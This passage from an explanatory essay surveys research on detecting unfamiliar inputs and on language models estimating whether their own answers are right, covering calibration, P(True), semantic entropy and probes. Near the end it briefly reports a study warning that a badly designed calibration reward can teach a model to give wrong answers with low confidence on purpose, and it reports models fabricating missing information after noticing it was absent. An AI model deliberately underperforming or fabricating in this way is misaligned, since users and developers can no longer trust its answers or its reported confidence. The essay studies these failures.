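The weight *rⱼ* gets smaller down the ranking, so the adjustment mostly affects the top few classes. The formula printed in the paper, read literally, shrinks the logits of typical images instead, but the surrounding description makes the intention clear. Softmax then runs over the known classes and the unknown one together. For example, a network with two classes might give a strange image a logit of 10 for "baseball" and 4 for "golf ball", which makes it 99.8% confident of a baseball. If the outlier probabilities are 0.95 and 0.5, and both weights are 1 for simplicity, the new logits are 0.5 for "baseball", 2 for "golf ball" and 11.5 for "unknown", so the system rejects the image.

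Bendale and Boult prove that a threshold on OpenMax's unknown probability limits open-space risk. A threshold on softmax probability has no such guarantee, because raising the top logit always raises the probability, no matter how far that takes the image from the training data. However, the guarantee applies to distances between logits, and a picture of an unknown kind of shark can have logits very similar to those of a known kind. OpenMax therefore also rejects an image when its highest probability is low.

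OpenMax was tested on AlexNet, then a well-known image classifier, with 80,000 images: 50,000 from the 1,000 known classes, 15,000 from 360 unknown classes, and 15,000 "fooling" images, which look meaningless to people but which a network labels with near certainty. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than the best softmax threshold, or 4.3% of the total. It was particularly good at rejecting the fooling images. Because those are artificial, the gain on ordinary photographs may be smaller than 4.3%.

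### Better classifiers are usually better detectors

Vaze and colleagues asked whether specialized methods were needed. They trained three methods on some classes from each of several standard image collections and used the remaining classes as unknowns. Accuracy on the known classes correlated at 0.95 with AUROC for detecting the unknown ones. Part of that correlation must come from differences between the collections, since handwritten digits are easy to classify and to distinguish from digits left out of training, while small photographs of 200 kinds of object are hard in both respects.

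A larger test removes most of this problem. The researchers took networks trained on the 1,000 standard classes of ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs, and chose two other sets of 1,000 classes as unknowns. The hard set contains classes close in meaning to the known ones, and the easy set contains distant ones. Across many network designs, the correlation was 0.88 on the hard set and 0.63 on the easy set. Within the ResNet family of networks, it was at least 0.99 on both.

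This weakens the earlier evidence for specialized methods. On TinyImageNet, with 20 known classes and 180 unknown ones, papers had reported an AUROC of 0.577 for the maximum softmax probability and up to 0.793 for specialized methods. The 0.577 came from a network trained for only 30 passes through the data. When Vaze and colleagues trained the same kind of network for longer, with better techniques, the maximum softmax probability reached 0.827, and switching to the maximum logit raised the AUROC to 0.830. Across six datasets, the switch added between 0.003 and 0.035, so most of the improvement came from training a better classifier.

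Unknown classes are harder to detect when they resemble the known ones, and this similarity matters much more than the number of unknown classes. A ResNet's AUROC was 0.787 on the easy ImageNet set and 0.728 on the hard one, where the unknown classes are more similar to the known ones. Going from 1,000 randomly chosen unknown classes to 10,000 lowered AUROC by only about 0.006. "Openness", a measure of difficulty that Scheirer and colleagues proposed, counts only the numbers of classes, so it doesn't capture the effect of similarity. Chatbots have similar trouble with requests that are close to the ones they support but don't match out-of-scope examples.

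Vaze and colleagues explain the correlation through calibration. The usual training objective rewards a network for being calibrated, so a better network should be better calibrated, and a calibrated network should have low confidence when it is likely to be wrong. But this argument only covers inputs from the known classes. On a picture of an unknown class, every answer the network can give is wrong, whatever its confidence. *MetaMax* (2022), which describes a later variant of OpenMax, notes that standard calibration methods assume a closed set of classes and cites work in which they did poorly on open sets. The correlation is a solid experimental result, but theory does not guarantee that it will hold for a new kind of input.

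One model, a vision transformer, departed from the trend on both ImageNet sets. Its design is similar to that of language models, and before learning the 1,000 known classes, it had trained on a larger version of ImageNet that included the supposedly unknown ones. A language model's training data normally includes supposedly unknown topics too, because it covers much of the internet. A tester can leave an intent out of the training data for a chatbot's classifier, as the experiments on CLINC150 did, but usually can't find a topic that is missing from the language model's training data.

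### Uncertainty and distance can both mislead

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that better classifiers cannot fully solve the problem. A detector is supposed to determine whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. Softmax and logit scores instead measure uncertainty about which known class the input belongs to, and distance scores measure how unusual its features are. An input from a different source can have ordinary features and be classified with high confidence, so both kinds of score can miss it.

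In one experiment, a small network learned to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart with 95% accuracy and was then given pictures of dogs. Detecting the dogs by Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. The likely reason is that dogs share the features that separate cats from airplanes and trucks, such as fur and four legs, and the network had no reason to learn what separates cats from dogs. This is about as hard as the task gets, because there were only three known classes and one of them was very close to the unknown class. Detectors don't usually fail this badly on standard collections.

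The researchers also estimated how well any detector could do with the features of larger networks. They trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on the features of images labeled as known or unknown. A real detector would not have these labels. Even so, the oracle could not fully separate known images from a difficult set of unknown ones. Its AUROC was below 0.95 even with the largest network they tried, which had been trained on internet-scale data. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible for any method that uses the features. That claim is a little strong, because a more flexible classifier might have found differences that the linear one missed.

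Some features differ between known and unknown images, but the many that don't can obscure them. In another oracle experiment, the researchers used the unknown images to select the most useful directions in feature space, which raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 0.10 on average. But the best directions for detecting one collection of unknown images made detection worse on others, so developers can't select them in advance unless they know what kind of unknown input to expect.

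Uncertainty can also be a misleading sign that an input is unfamiliar. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a network trained on ImageNet is rightly unsure which label to give them. Uncertainty scores separated these photographs from unknown images with an AUROC of about 0.6. Conversely, networks were as confident about unfamiliar close-up pictures of striped textures as about familiar objects, so the scores were close to chance at telling them apart.

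Li and colleagues found the same pattern in text with BART, a language model from 2019. They trained it to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A cut-off that let through 95% of familiar sentence pairs also let through more than 95% of the pairs from SNLI and more than 92% from QNLI, two other collections.

SNLI uses the same task and three labels the model was trained on, so the model may well answer correctly, in which case letting the pairs through does no harm. The task in QNLI is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, which none of the three labels describes. Letting a pair through counts equally as a missed detection in both collections, although the output is certain to be useless only for QNLI.

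Several obvious remedies have limits too. One is to train the network on examples of unknown inputs as an extra class. In one test the known classes were keyboards and porcupines, and the extra class contained cups and skyscrapers. The network then recognized bottles and cans, which look like cups, as unknown, but it failed to do so for hamsters and mice. A related technique, outlier exposure, trains the network to be unsure about a large collection of unrelated images. It improved detection of most new classes but lowered accuracy by over 10% on noisy, blurred or otherwise altered pictures of known ones. Users would often rather have a correct answer about a blurred photograph than a warning that it is blurred.

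Another method is to model the training data and flag inputs that are improbable under that model. This also falls short, because judging where an input came from requires knowing how probable it is under other sources too. Suppose known inputs are numbers drawn from a bell curve centred on 0, and others come from a curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The values 2 and −2 are equally rare among known inputs. Yet if the two sources are equally common, a 2 is about 7 times as likely to come from the second curve as from the first, while a −2 is about 400 times as likely to come from the first. A detector needs the ratio of the two probabilities, and the training data supplies only one of them.

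### What the theorems rule out

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied the same difficulty mathematically in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. They considered algorithms that train only on known classes and are then tested on a mixture of known and unknown inputs. They called detection learnable for a set of situations if a single algorithm, as its training data grows, approaches the best result its type of model could achieve in every one of them. They proved that, apart from trivial cases, no algorithm can do this for the set of all conceivable situations.

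One obstacle is overlap, where the same input can belong to a known class or an unknown one. Suppose a shop's chatbot supports questions about orders for phone cases but not about complaints, and a customer writes, "Where is my case?" The chatbot should accept the message if nearly everyone who writes this has ordered a phone case, and reject it if nearly everyone has filed a complaint. The chatbot can't learn which is true from any amount of training data, because that data contains only supported requests. Fang and colleagues prove that, with one known class and standard types of network, any overlap makes detection unlearnable when learnability is defined by error rates. They suspect that there are exceptions when there are several known classes.

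Detection can be unlearnable even when known and unknown inputs never overlap. This happens when there are infinitely many possible inputs and the model has limited capacity, as ordinary neural networks do. No finite set of examples is then enough to locate the border of the known region accurately enough for every possible arrangement of the unknown inputs.

The positive results need stronger assumptions:

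- If there are finitely many possible inputs and no overlap, a large enough network can learn detection. Digital images and messages of limited length do meet the first condition, but there are so many possible ones that a promise about ever more training data is of little practical comfort.
- If there are finitely many possible distributions of known data, error rates can approach the best achievable exactly when one detector can do nearly as well as possible on the known inputs and on every kind of unknown input at once.
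- If every unknown input is at least some fixed distance from every known one, detection is again learnable under mild further conditions. Comparing a new input with its nearest training examples is then enough.

A photograph of a dog sent to a chest X-ray program probably meets the last condition. An X-ray of a disease missing from the training data probably doesn't, and Fang and colleagues describe cases this close to the training data as an open question. They conclude that no detector will work everywhere and that different settings need different ones. The theorems rule out a guarantee for a developer who assumes nothing about the unknown inputs, but they don't show that detectors fail in practice.

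### Summaries and translations

A model that writes text has no fixed list of classes, so researchers had to adapt the scores. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) does this for summarization and translation, and also checks the quality of the models' output. That makes it unusually useful here, even though its models are far weaker than today's.

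The summarization experiment used PEGASUS, a Google model, which was first trained on BBC news articles and then given articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, Reddit stories, and chat dialogues. One common failure on CNN articles was the summary "All images are copyrighted".

The natural counterpart of softmax confidence is perplexity, which is low when the model assigns high probabilities to the words it produces. For an output of *T* words or word pieces, it is

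exp(−(1/*T*) Σₜ log *p*(*yₜ* | *y*₁ … *yₜ*₋₁, *x*))

where *x* is the input and *yₜ* the piece of text at position *t*. Perplexity was a poor detector of new sources. For CNN and *Daily Mail* articles its AUROC was 0.424, which is below chance, because the model was on the whole more confident about these articles than about those from the BBC.

Ren and colleagues proposed a relative distance. They average the model's internal values over a text to get one embedding, then compute its Mahalanobis distance from the BBC data and from a broad sample of web text. The score is the first distance minus the second, so it is positive when the text looks more like the general web than like the BBC. The second distance adds a comparison with other text, which the first distance lacks. They can compute the score for the input or for the model's summary. The table gives the results for the summary and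 paid workers' ratings of 100 summaries from each source.

| Source of the text | AUROC, perplexity | AUROC, relative distance | Average rating (best possible is 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC (the training source) | – | – | 0.70 |
| CNN and *Daily Mail* | 0.424 | 0.958 | 0.62 |
| Reddit stories | 0.909 | 0.998 | 0.45 |
| Chat dialogues | 0.851 | 0.998 | 0.38 |

Relative distance detects all three new sources very well, and summaries are generally worse for less familiar sources. But summaries of CNN and *Daily Mail* articles were only slightly worse than summaries of BBC articles. A system that declined every input it recognized as new would refuse CNN and *Daily Mail* articles almost as often as chat dialogues, with much less benefit.

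The difference between novelty and failure is clearer in translation. Ren and colleagues trained an English–French model on a standard dataset and scored its translations with BLEURT, an automatic measure of quality that ranges from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.674 on held-out text from the training source. One set of online news discussions was easy to recognize as new, with an AUROC of 0.863 for the relative distance of the input, but its translations scored 0.671, almost the same as the held-out text. The detector did worse than chance on legal texts, with an AUROC of 0.389, but their translations had the highest score, 0.781. The researchers found that the legal texts shared an unusually large part of their vocabulary with the training data. Passages from the Koran were easy to detect (AUROC 0.957) and badly translated (BLEURT 0.491).

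These are averages over whole collections. A system can use novelty to decide whether to show a particular summary only if novelty predicts quality from text to text. Ren and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings and is 1 when they agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Among BBC articles, the tau between the familiarity of the input and the human rating of the summary was 0.015, so familiarity was almost useless for spotting bad summaries. Perplexity, which had failed at detecting new sources, reached 0.256. When the researchers pooled all four sources, familiarity's tau rose to 0.336. Much of that rise probably comes from differences between the sources, since chat dialogues are both less familiar and worse summarized than news.

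For translation, novelty was a weaker signal than perplexity even on the pooled data, with a tau of 0.195 compared with 0.286. Combining the two signals gave the best predictions in both tasks. The simplest version ranks all outputs by perplexity and again by relative distance, then adds the two percentile ranks. On the pooled data, its tau was 0.415 for summaries and 0.361 for translations. These correlations are modest, but the combination did better than separate models built to judge the quality of summaries or translations.

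Ren and colleagues call the resulting policy selective generation. The system withholds the outputs with the worst combined scores and shows the rest. It withheld summaries of Reddit stories and chat dialogues first, and kept nearly all the news summaries, including those of CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, until it was withholding about 30% of the total. This is better than rejecting everything new, because it lets a model work on unfamiliar sources that it can handle.

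Later work has made detection more precise. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) point out in *AP-OOD* that averaging a model's internal values across the words of a text can hide what is unusual about it. Suppose each familiar text has two words, one at (1, 1) and the other at (−1, −1), while each new text has its words at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Every text then averages to (0, 0), so comparing averages cannot separate the two kinds. Their method makes several comparisons with the training data, learns which words to weight more heavily in each, and adds up the differences.

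They report the share of new texts that get through when the cut-off accepts 95% of familiar ones. On a summarization test similar to Ren and colleagues', using the model's inputs, the method reduced this share from 39.7% with the ordinary Mahalanobis distance to 4.7%. For CNN and *Daily Mail* articles alone, the share fell from 92.2% to 12.9%. Unlike the relative distance, the method needs no sample of outside text. Translation remains difficult, with 70.4% of new sentences still getting through, compared with 77.1% for the best earlier method.

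Hofmann and colleagues present detection as a defence against hallucination, where a model writes something nonsensical or unfaithful to its input. But on these scores, a detector gets full credit for flagging a CNN article whether its summary is excellent or reads "All images are copyrighted". A drop from 39.7% to 4.7% therefore doesn't show that users of a system with this method would see fewer bad summaries.

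### Novelty and failure

Even perfect detection of new inputs can leave most errors in place. Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 requests, of which 100 are unlike anything in its training data, and it fails on 20% of those and 10% of the rest. If it declines every request that a perfect novelty detector flags, it avoids 20 failures but withholds 80 good answers, and it still fails on 90 familiar requests. The detector becomes worthwhile as the failure rate on new inputs rises well above the rate on familiar ones. This was roughly the case for PEGASUS when it was given chat dialogues after training on a single broadcaster's news.

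A general assistant is more often in the opposite position. The sonnet about the heron was an odd request but an easy one. The question about the invented novel *Starlight Reverie* looked ordinary, so any score based on overall resemblance between requests is likely to treat it as familiar.

The image research does apply to assistants with a narrow job. A bank that uses a model only for accounts and cards can collect one set of ordinary customer requests and another of general conversation, then compare a new request's distance from each set. It can also run the detector on its logs to find new kinds of requests for staff to examine. A false alarm there takes up a few minutes of staff time but doesn't leave a customer without an answer.

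Novelty is at best one signal among several for deciding whether to answer a request. Perplexity was the better guide to quality within the BBC articles, and it reflects both the model's input and its output. An obvious next step is to have a language model estimate directly whether its own answer is right.

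## Can a language model tell when its own answer is likely to be wrong?

Language models can often rank their right answers above their wrong ones well enough to be useful. The ranking is less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of questions, and the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant can distort it. It also tends to miss errors that a model makes consistently.

To decide which questions to skip, an assistant needs to rank its answers by how likely they are to be right, more than it needs calibration. A model that gets 70 of 100 questions right and gives every answer a confidence of 70% is perfectly calibrated, but any cut-off makes it answer either everything or nothing. A second model also gets 70 right, but it assigns 95% confidence to 60 answers, of which 57 are right, and 32.5% to the other 40, of which 13 are right. It is also perfectly calibrated, and skipping the 40 doubtful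 questions cuts its selective risk (the error rate on the questions it answers) from 30% to 5%.

### How to measure a model's confidence

A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The simplest signal of whether its answer is right is therefore the probability it gives that answer, or the letter it picks in a multiple-choice test. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that these probabilities were well calibrated for Anthropic's larger models of the time, as long as the options were labeled with letters. When they replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell sharply, because the models were biased against choosing it. Some later models have the opposite bias and choose "Unknown" too often.

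Free-text answers are harder to score. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital is Paris" mean the same thing, but the model splits the probability among them, so an answer may have a low probability only because it can be phrased in many ways.

P(True) gets around this by having the model judge a finished answer. The developer shows the model a question and its own proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and compares the logits of the two replies:

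P(True) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*)), where *z* = logit(True) − logit(False)

If the logits are 3 and 1, then *z* is 2 and P(True) is 0.88. Kadavath and colleagues found that P(True) was usually near 50% unless the prompt included worked examples. Letting the model read five of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them also helped, mostly on questions with short answers.

A developer can correct poor calibration with a set of graded answers. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) replace *z* with *αz* + *β* and choose the two constants to fit 500 such answers. For example, if answers with a *z* of 2 are right only 60% of the time, *α* = 0.5 and *β* = −0.6 would lower their score from 88% to 60%. As long as *α* is positive, the correction keeps the answers in the same order, so it can't improve discrimination.

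P(IK), for "I know", is a model's estimate, made before it answers, of the probability that it knows the answer. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each training question and graded them. If the model got 20 right, the training data included 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". They then trained the model, with an extra output attached, to predict the label. P(IK) was 18% for a question asking which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. It rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, although the training questions had come without articles.

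P(IK) estimates the chance that a model will answer correctly, which it can do without knowing the answer. In an example the paper credits to the researcher Owain Evans, a model asked to name a composite number from 1 to 100 could be right about three quarters of the time by picking at random.

A developer can also ask the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. This works with any commercial model, because it needs no access to probabilities or internal values. But the model generates this number as text, like the rest of its answer, and it may reflect how people usually express confidence.

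Agreement among several answers is another signal. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample ten answers to a question and group those with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a language model checks. In its simplest version, the semantic entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*(*c*) log *p*(*c*)

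where *p*(*c*) is the share of answers in group *c*. One of their examples asks for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. If six answers name the protein KRAS G12C, which is right, and four name KRAS G12D, the entropy is 0.67. If all ten agree it is 0, and if all ten differ it is 2.3.

The last main signal comes from a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text. Farquhar and colleagues compared semantic entropy with a probe that predicted whether an answer was right. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for the probe. The probe did even worse when it was trained on questions from a different dataset. These were 2023 models, and P(True) improved with model size, so the gap between it and semantic entropy may be smaller now.

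Semantic entropy also takes a lot of computation, since every question needs ten answers and many comparisons. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes later probes that estimate semantic entropy from activations with much less computation.

### Unfamiliar kinds of question

A confidence signal is most valuable on questions its developer didn't anticipate. To test a signal on such questions, Kadavath and colleagues trained one P(IK) classifier on trivia alone and another on trivia, arithmetic, Python programming and LAMBADA, a test in which the model supplies the last word of a passage. Neither classifier was trained on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Lower scores are better, and always predicting 50%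 scores 0.25.

| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier, trained on trivia | Brier, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The trivia classifier ranked arithmetic questions very well, but its probabilities for them were poor. On LAMBADA it gave nearly everything a low score, which was much worse than predicting 50% every time. GSM8K is the fairest test of the second classifier because it was new to both classifiers. More varied training raised the AUROC on GSM8K from 0.624 to 0.752, but the second classifier was overconfident, while the first had been mostly underconfident. A developer who had corrected for the underconfidence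 would have made the overconfidence worse.

P(IK) may also measure how hard a question is for models in general rather than for the model being tested. To check, Kadavath and colleagues trained classifiers for two models, A and B, of equal size that had learned from different text. On questions that only A answered correctly, A's average P(IK) was 46.3% and B's was 40.9%. On questions that only B answered correctly, A's was 40.8% and B's was 47.7%. The scores reflect some self-knowledge, but a difference of about six points is small when one model is right and the other wrong, so P(IK) could easily miss a gap in knowledge that only one model has.

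Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, showed that a single confidence cut-off for answering works poorly when a model faces both familiar and unfamiliar questions. They trained BERT on SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages, then tested it on mixtures of SQuAD and other collections, such as questions about news articles. When BERT gave an answer a probability of 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD questions and 45% of the time on the others. Any one cut-off was therefore too strict for SQuAD questions or too lenient for the others. Declining all unfamiliar questions would also have lost many correct answers, since BERT got 40–50% right on most of the other collections.

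To keep 80% of its answers correct, the system could answer only 48.2% of the questions. The researchers then trained a small second model, called a calibrator, to predict BERT's mistakes from its five highest probabilities and the lengths of the passage and answer. With a calibrator trained only on SQuAD examples, the system could answer 53.7% of the questions at the same accuracy. Replacing half of those examples with ones from a third collection, not used in the test, raised the share to 56.1%. Ranking every correct answer above every wrong one would have raised it to 74.9%, so the calibrator achieved less than half of the possible improvement.

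Predicting mistakes also proved different from recognizing unanswerable questions. When Kamath and colleagues used the calibrator to find questions whose passage did not contain the answer, it scored 54.0%, compared with 48.9% for always giving the more common response.

BERT is an old model, but similar problems appeared in two studies from 2026. Terven and colleagues trained an add-on for Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, to judge which answers to release. On TriviaQA, the trivia dataset it was trained on, the add-on raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and reduced selective risk from 23.0% to 14.5%, compared with calibrated P(True). But on NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries, it scored worse than it would have by never answering, under a rule that penalizes wrong answers.

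Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found that P(True) also transferred badly from TriviaQA to PopQA, which asks about both famous and obscure subjects. With a threshold of 0.75, it did worse than simply telling the model to reply with an answer or "I abstain". Most of the models in these two studies are small, and P(True) might transfer better with a frontier model.

### Stated confidence in recent models

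Companies often don't reveal the token probabilities of their best models, so tests of those models mostly use stated confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Some questions required careful arithmetic or spatial reasoning, some asked for a particular word in a well-known book, and some were close to unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026.

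With four options, guessing at random and stating 25% gives a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103. Five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. GPT-5 improved from 0.141 at its low reasoning setting to 0.117 at the standard one, but scored 0.121 at the high one.

The researchers conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was not the best calibrated. That is hard to support, because its Brier score matched Opus 4.6's to three decimal places, and the Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82.7% of its answers right, so stating 82.7% confidence every time would have scored 0.143. Its actual score was 0.103 (lower is better), so its confidence did help to separate right answers from wrong ones.

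A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, almost the same as the best models, but got only 70.5% right. Stating 70.5% confidence on every question would have scored 0.208, so the volunteer's confidence was considerably more informative than Gemini's. This result comes from one person on one test, and someone who can search the web has a good idea of whether the search succeeded.

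*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested AI agents on questions they had to research. GPT-5.6-sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, came close to the model that always says 70%. Its stated confidence averaged about 98%, and it was right about 82% of the time. Subtracting 16 points from each stated confidence would correct the average but leave the answers ranked in the same order. In the version of the test with buried evidence, 118 answers had a stated confidence of at least 90%, and about 22 of them were wrong. Five had a confidence between 60% and 89%, and four of those were wrong. A cut-off of 90% would therefore have stopped four errors and let about 22 through. Anthropic's Fable 5 stated a wider range of confidence levels and was better calibrated.

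Language models show signs of improvement in the narrower task of grading other models' work. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that the verdicts of newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, match their stated confidence better than those of their predecessors, although a verdict can match the stated confidence and still be wrong.

### What post-training does to confidence

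Post-training turns a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into an assistant. It usually combines supervised fine-tuning on example responses with reinforcement learning or a related method that rewards good responses. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites earlier work, including OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), that found base models were well calibrated but became less so after post-training.

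A likely reason is that the two kinds of training reward different things. Suppose that for some kind of question, answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B 30%. A model trained to predict text does best by giving A a probability of 70%. If it is instead rewarded for each right answer, it does best by answering A every time, so its probability for A moves towards 100%.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of one Mistral model. The base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were fairly well calibrated over the meanings of their answers. The version also trained on pairs of better and worse responses was significantly miscalibrated. Moon found the same pattern in four families of open models, where this kind of preference training came with 9.3 percentage points more overconfidence on multiple-choice questions.

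Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured the change in six open-weight models using expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. From the base model to the finished assistant, the error rose by an average of 15.8 percentage points, while accuracy rose by about 5. The increase in error varied widely between models. Llama 3.1 70B's error went from 5.7% to 10.9%, while the much smaller Gemma 3 4B's went from 6.2% to 42.1%.

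The researchers also found that models were more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's. The average difference was 15.8 percentage points for P(True) and 18.1 for stated percentages. Presenting the model's answer as the user's therefore improved calibration without extra computation. But the researchers tested all four options of each question, so three quarters of the "own" answers were wrong, and many were answers the model would never have chosen. The benefit may be smaller for answers a model actually gives.

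A model that is poorly calibrated after post-training may still contain information about how likely its answers are to be right. Kadavath and colleagues corrected most of the miscalibration in an Anthropic assistant by dividing its logits by 2.5. With two options whose logits differ by 5, this reduces the top probability from 99.3% to 88.1%. The same divisor worked on three tests.

For models that reason at length, the effect also depends on when the developer measures confidence. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same maths problems. One imitated a stronger model's correct solutions (supervised fine-tuning), one received a reward for each right answer (reinforcement learning), and one wrote its own solutions and learned from the stronger model's probabilities for each token (on-policy distillation).

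The confidence score is high when the model strongly favours one next token and low when it spreads its probability over several. The score was first used, before the model did any reasoning, to predict which problems the model would solve. Many solutions to each problem were then sampled, and a majority vote among all of them was compared with a vote among the most confident 10%.

| Training | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, all solutions vote | Accuracy, most confident 10% vote |
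|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

The model trained with reinforcement learning gave the worst signal before reasoning and the best after it. Its AUROC of 0.320 before reasoning means it was usually more confident about the problems it would fail than about those it would solve. That early score only measures how sure the model is of the first token of its reply, which probably has little to do with whether it can solve the problem. Once the model had settled on an approach, its confidence differed more between right and wrong solutions.

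After distillation, the pattern reversed. Confidence was useful early on, but later in the reasoning the model became more confident in wrong solutions than in right ones. Supervised fine-tuning gave the best signal during reasoning. When Li and colleagues stopped low-confidence solutions early and used 30% of the usual number of tokens, accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 18.8% to 26.9%.

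These results come from one small model and four mathematics tests, two of them with only 30 problems each, so the methods may rank differently elsewhere. They do show that a cut-off chosen for one version of a model can be harmful for the next, even when the new version is more accurate. Developers can also reward calibration directly during training. However, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that a badly designed reward can teach a model to give wrong answers with low confidence on purpose.

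### Evidence from inside the model

A model's activations sometimes contain information about its limits that its answers don't reflect. In 2024, Ferrando and colleagues searched Google's Gemma 2 models for features, which are patterns of activation that tend to occur in response to one kind of thing. Some features were active for familiar athletes, films, songs and cities, and others for unfamiliar ones. Strengthening the "unfamiliar" features made the assistant decline questions about well-known subjects, and strengthening the "familiar" ones made it invent facts about subjects it didn't know. The researchers had found these features in the base model, which suggests that post-training used an existing ability to recognize names.

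Anthropic researchers described a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. One group of features is active by default and leads the model to reply that it can't answer. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates other features that suppress this default group. When the model was given an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin, the default features stayed active and it said it didn't know who he was. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model claimed that Batkin played chess.

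This helps explain some of the answers that models confidently make up. A model can recognize a name without knowing a particular fact about the person. If someone asks how many parking tickets Michael Jordan got in 1994, the name may switch off the model's default of declining to answer, even though it doesn't know the number.

Reasoning models can also detect that a question has no answer and still answer it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested five open-weight models on maths problems that lacked necessary information or were otherwise impossible. One was to evaluate [(1 ⊗ 2) ⊗ 3] − [1 ⊗ (2 ⊗ 3)] without a definition of ⊗. The prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable, but the models did so in only 17–54% of cases. Sometimes they made up the missing information, and sometimes they repeated the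 same reasoning until they reached the length limit, even after writing that information might be missing.

The researchers trained probes on the models' activations to tell solvable problems from unsolvable ones. The probes became more accurate as the reasoning progressed, and for most models their accuracy was above 80% by the end. The researchers also interrupted the reasoning and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where a model had been repeating the same reasoning, it could then say "I don't know".

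The title's claim that the models "err knowingly" goes further than this evidence. A probe can find information that the model never uses, and it may partly detect signs of how the researchers altered the problems. The researchers also asked the models to explain why each problem was unanswerable, which told the models that it was. Better evidence comes from a practical test of a system that monitored the activations and prompted the model to abstain when appropriate. The system increased abstention in the weakest model from 16.9% to 60.9%, while its accuracy on solvable problems fell by only about one percentage point.

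### Errors that a model repeats

Semantic entropy works when a model's wrong answers vary. Farquhar and colleagues call these errors confabulations and say their method doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong, for instance because it learned a common misconception. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates errors in a similar way but tests them by rephrasing the question. Unlike Farquhar and colleagues, it uses "confabulation" for errors that recur under every phrasing. If some rephrasing produces the right answer, the model has the knowledge, and comparing answers across phrasings might reveal the error. If none does, the answers agree and the error looks like knowledge.

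Checking whether answers agree can also cause false alarms. A model asked ten times to name a composite number could give ten different right answers, which would produce the highest possible entropy for ten samples. Even a small difference in detail can cause a false alarm. One of Farquhar and colleagues' models dated the launch of a television service to 1998 in some answers and to 1 October 1998 in others, and the method wrongly flagged it as uncertain.

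The other signals have trouble with repeated errors too. Suppose a government changed the limit on home-office deductions after a model's training ended. The model gives the old figure in all ten samples, so the semantic entropy is 0. Token probabilities, P(True) and stated confidence are all high because they draw on the same training text, where the old figure appears throughout. P(IK) and probes learn from graded answers, so they could in principle learn to flag questions about tax limits. But they would need training examples in which the model's figure was out of date, and whoever graded those examples would have to know that the figure had changed.

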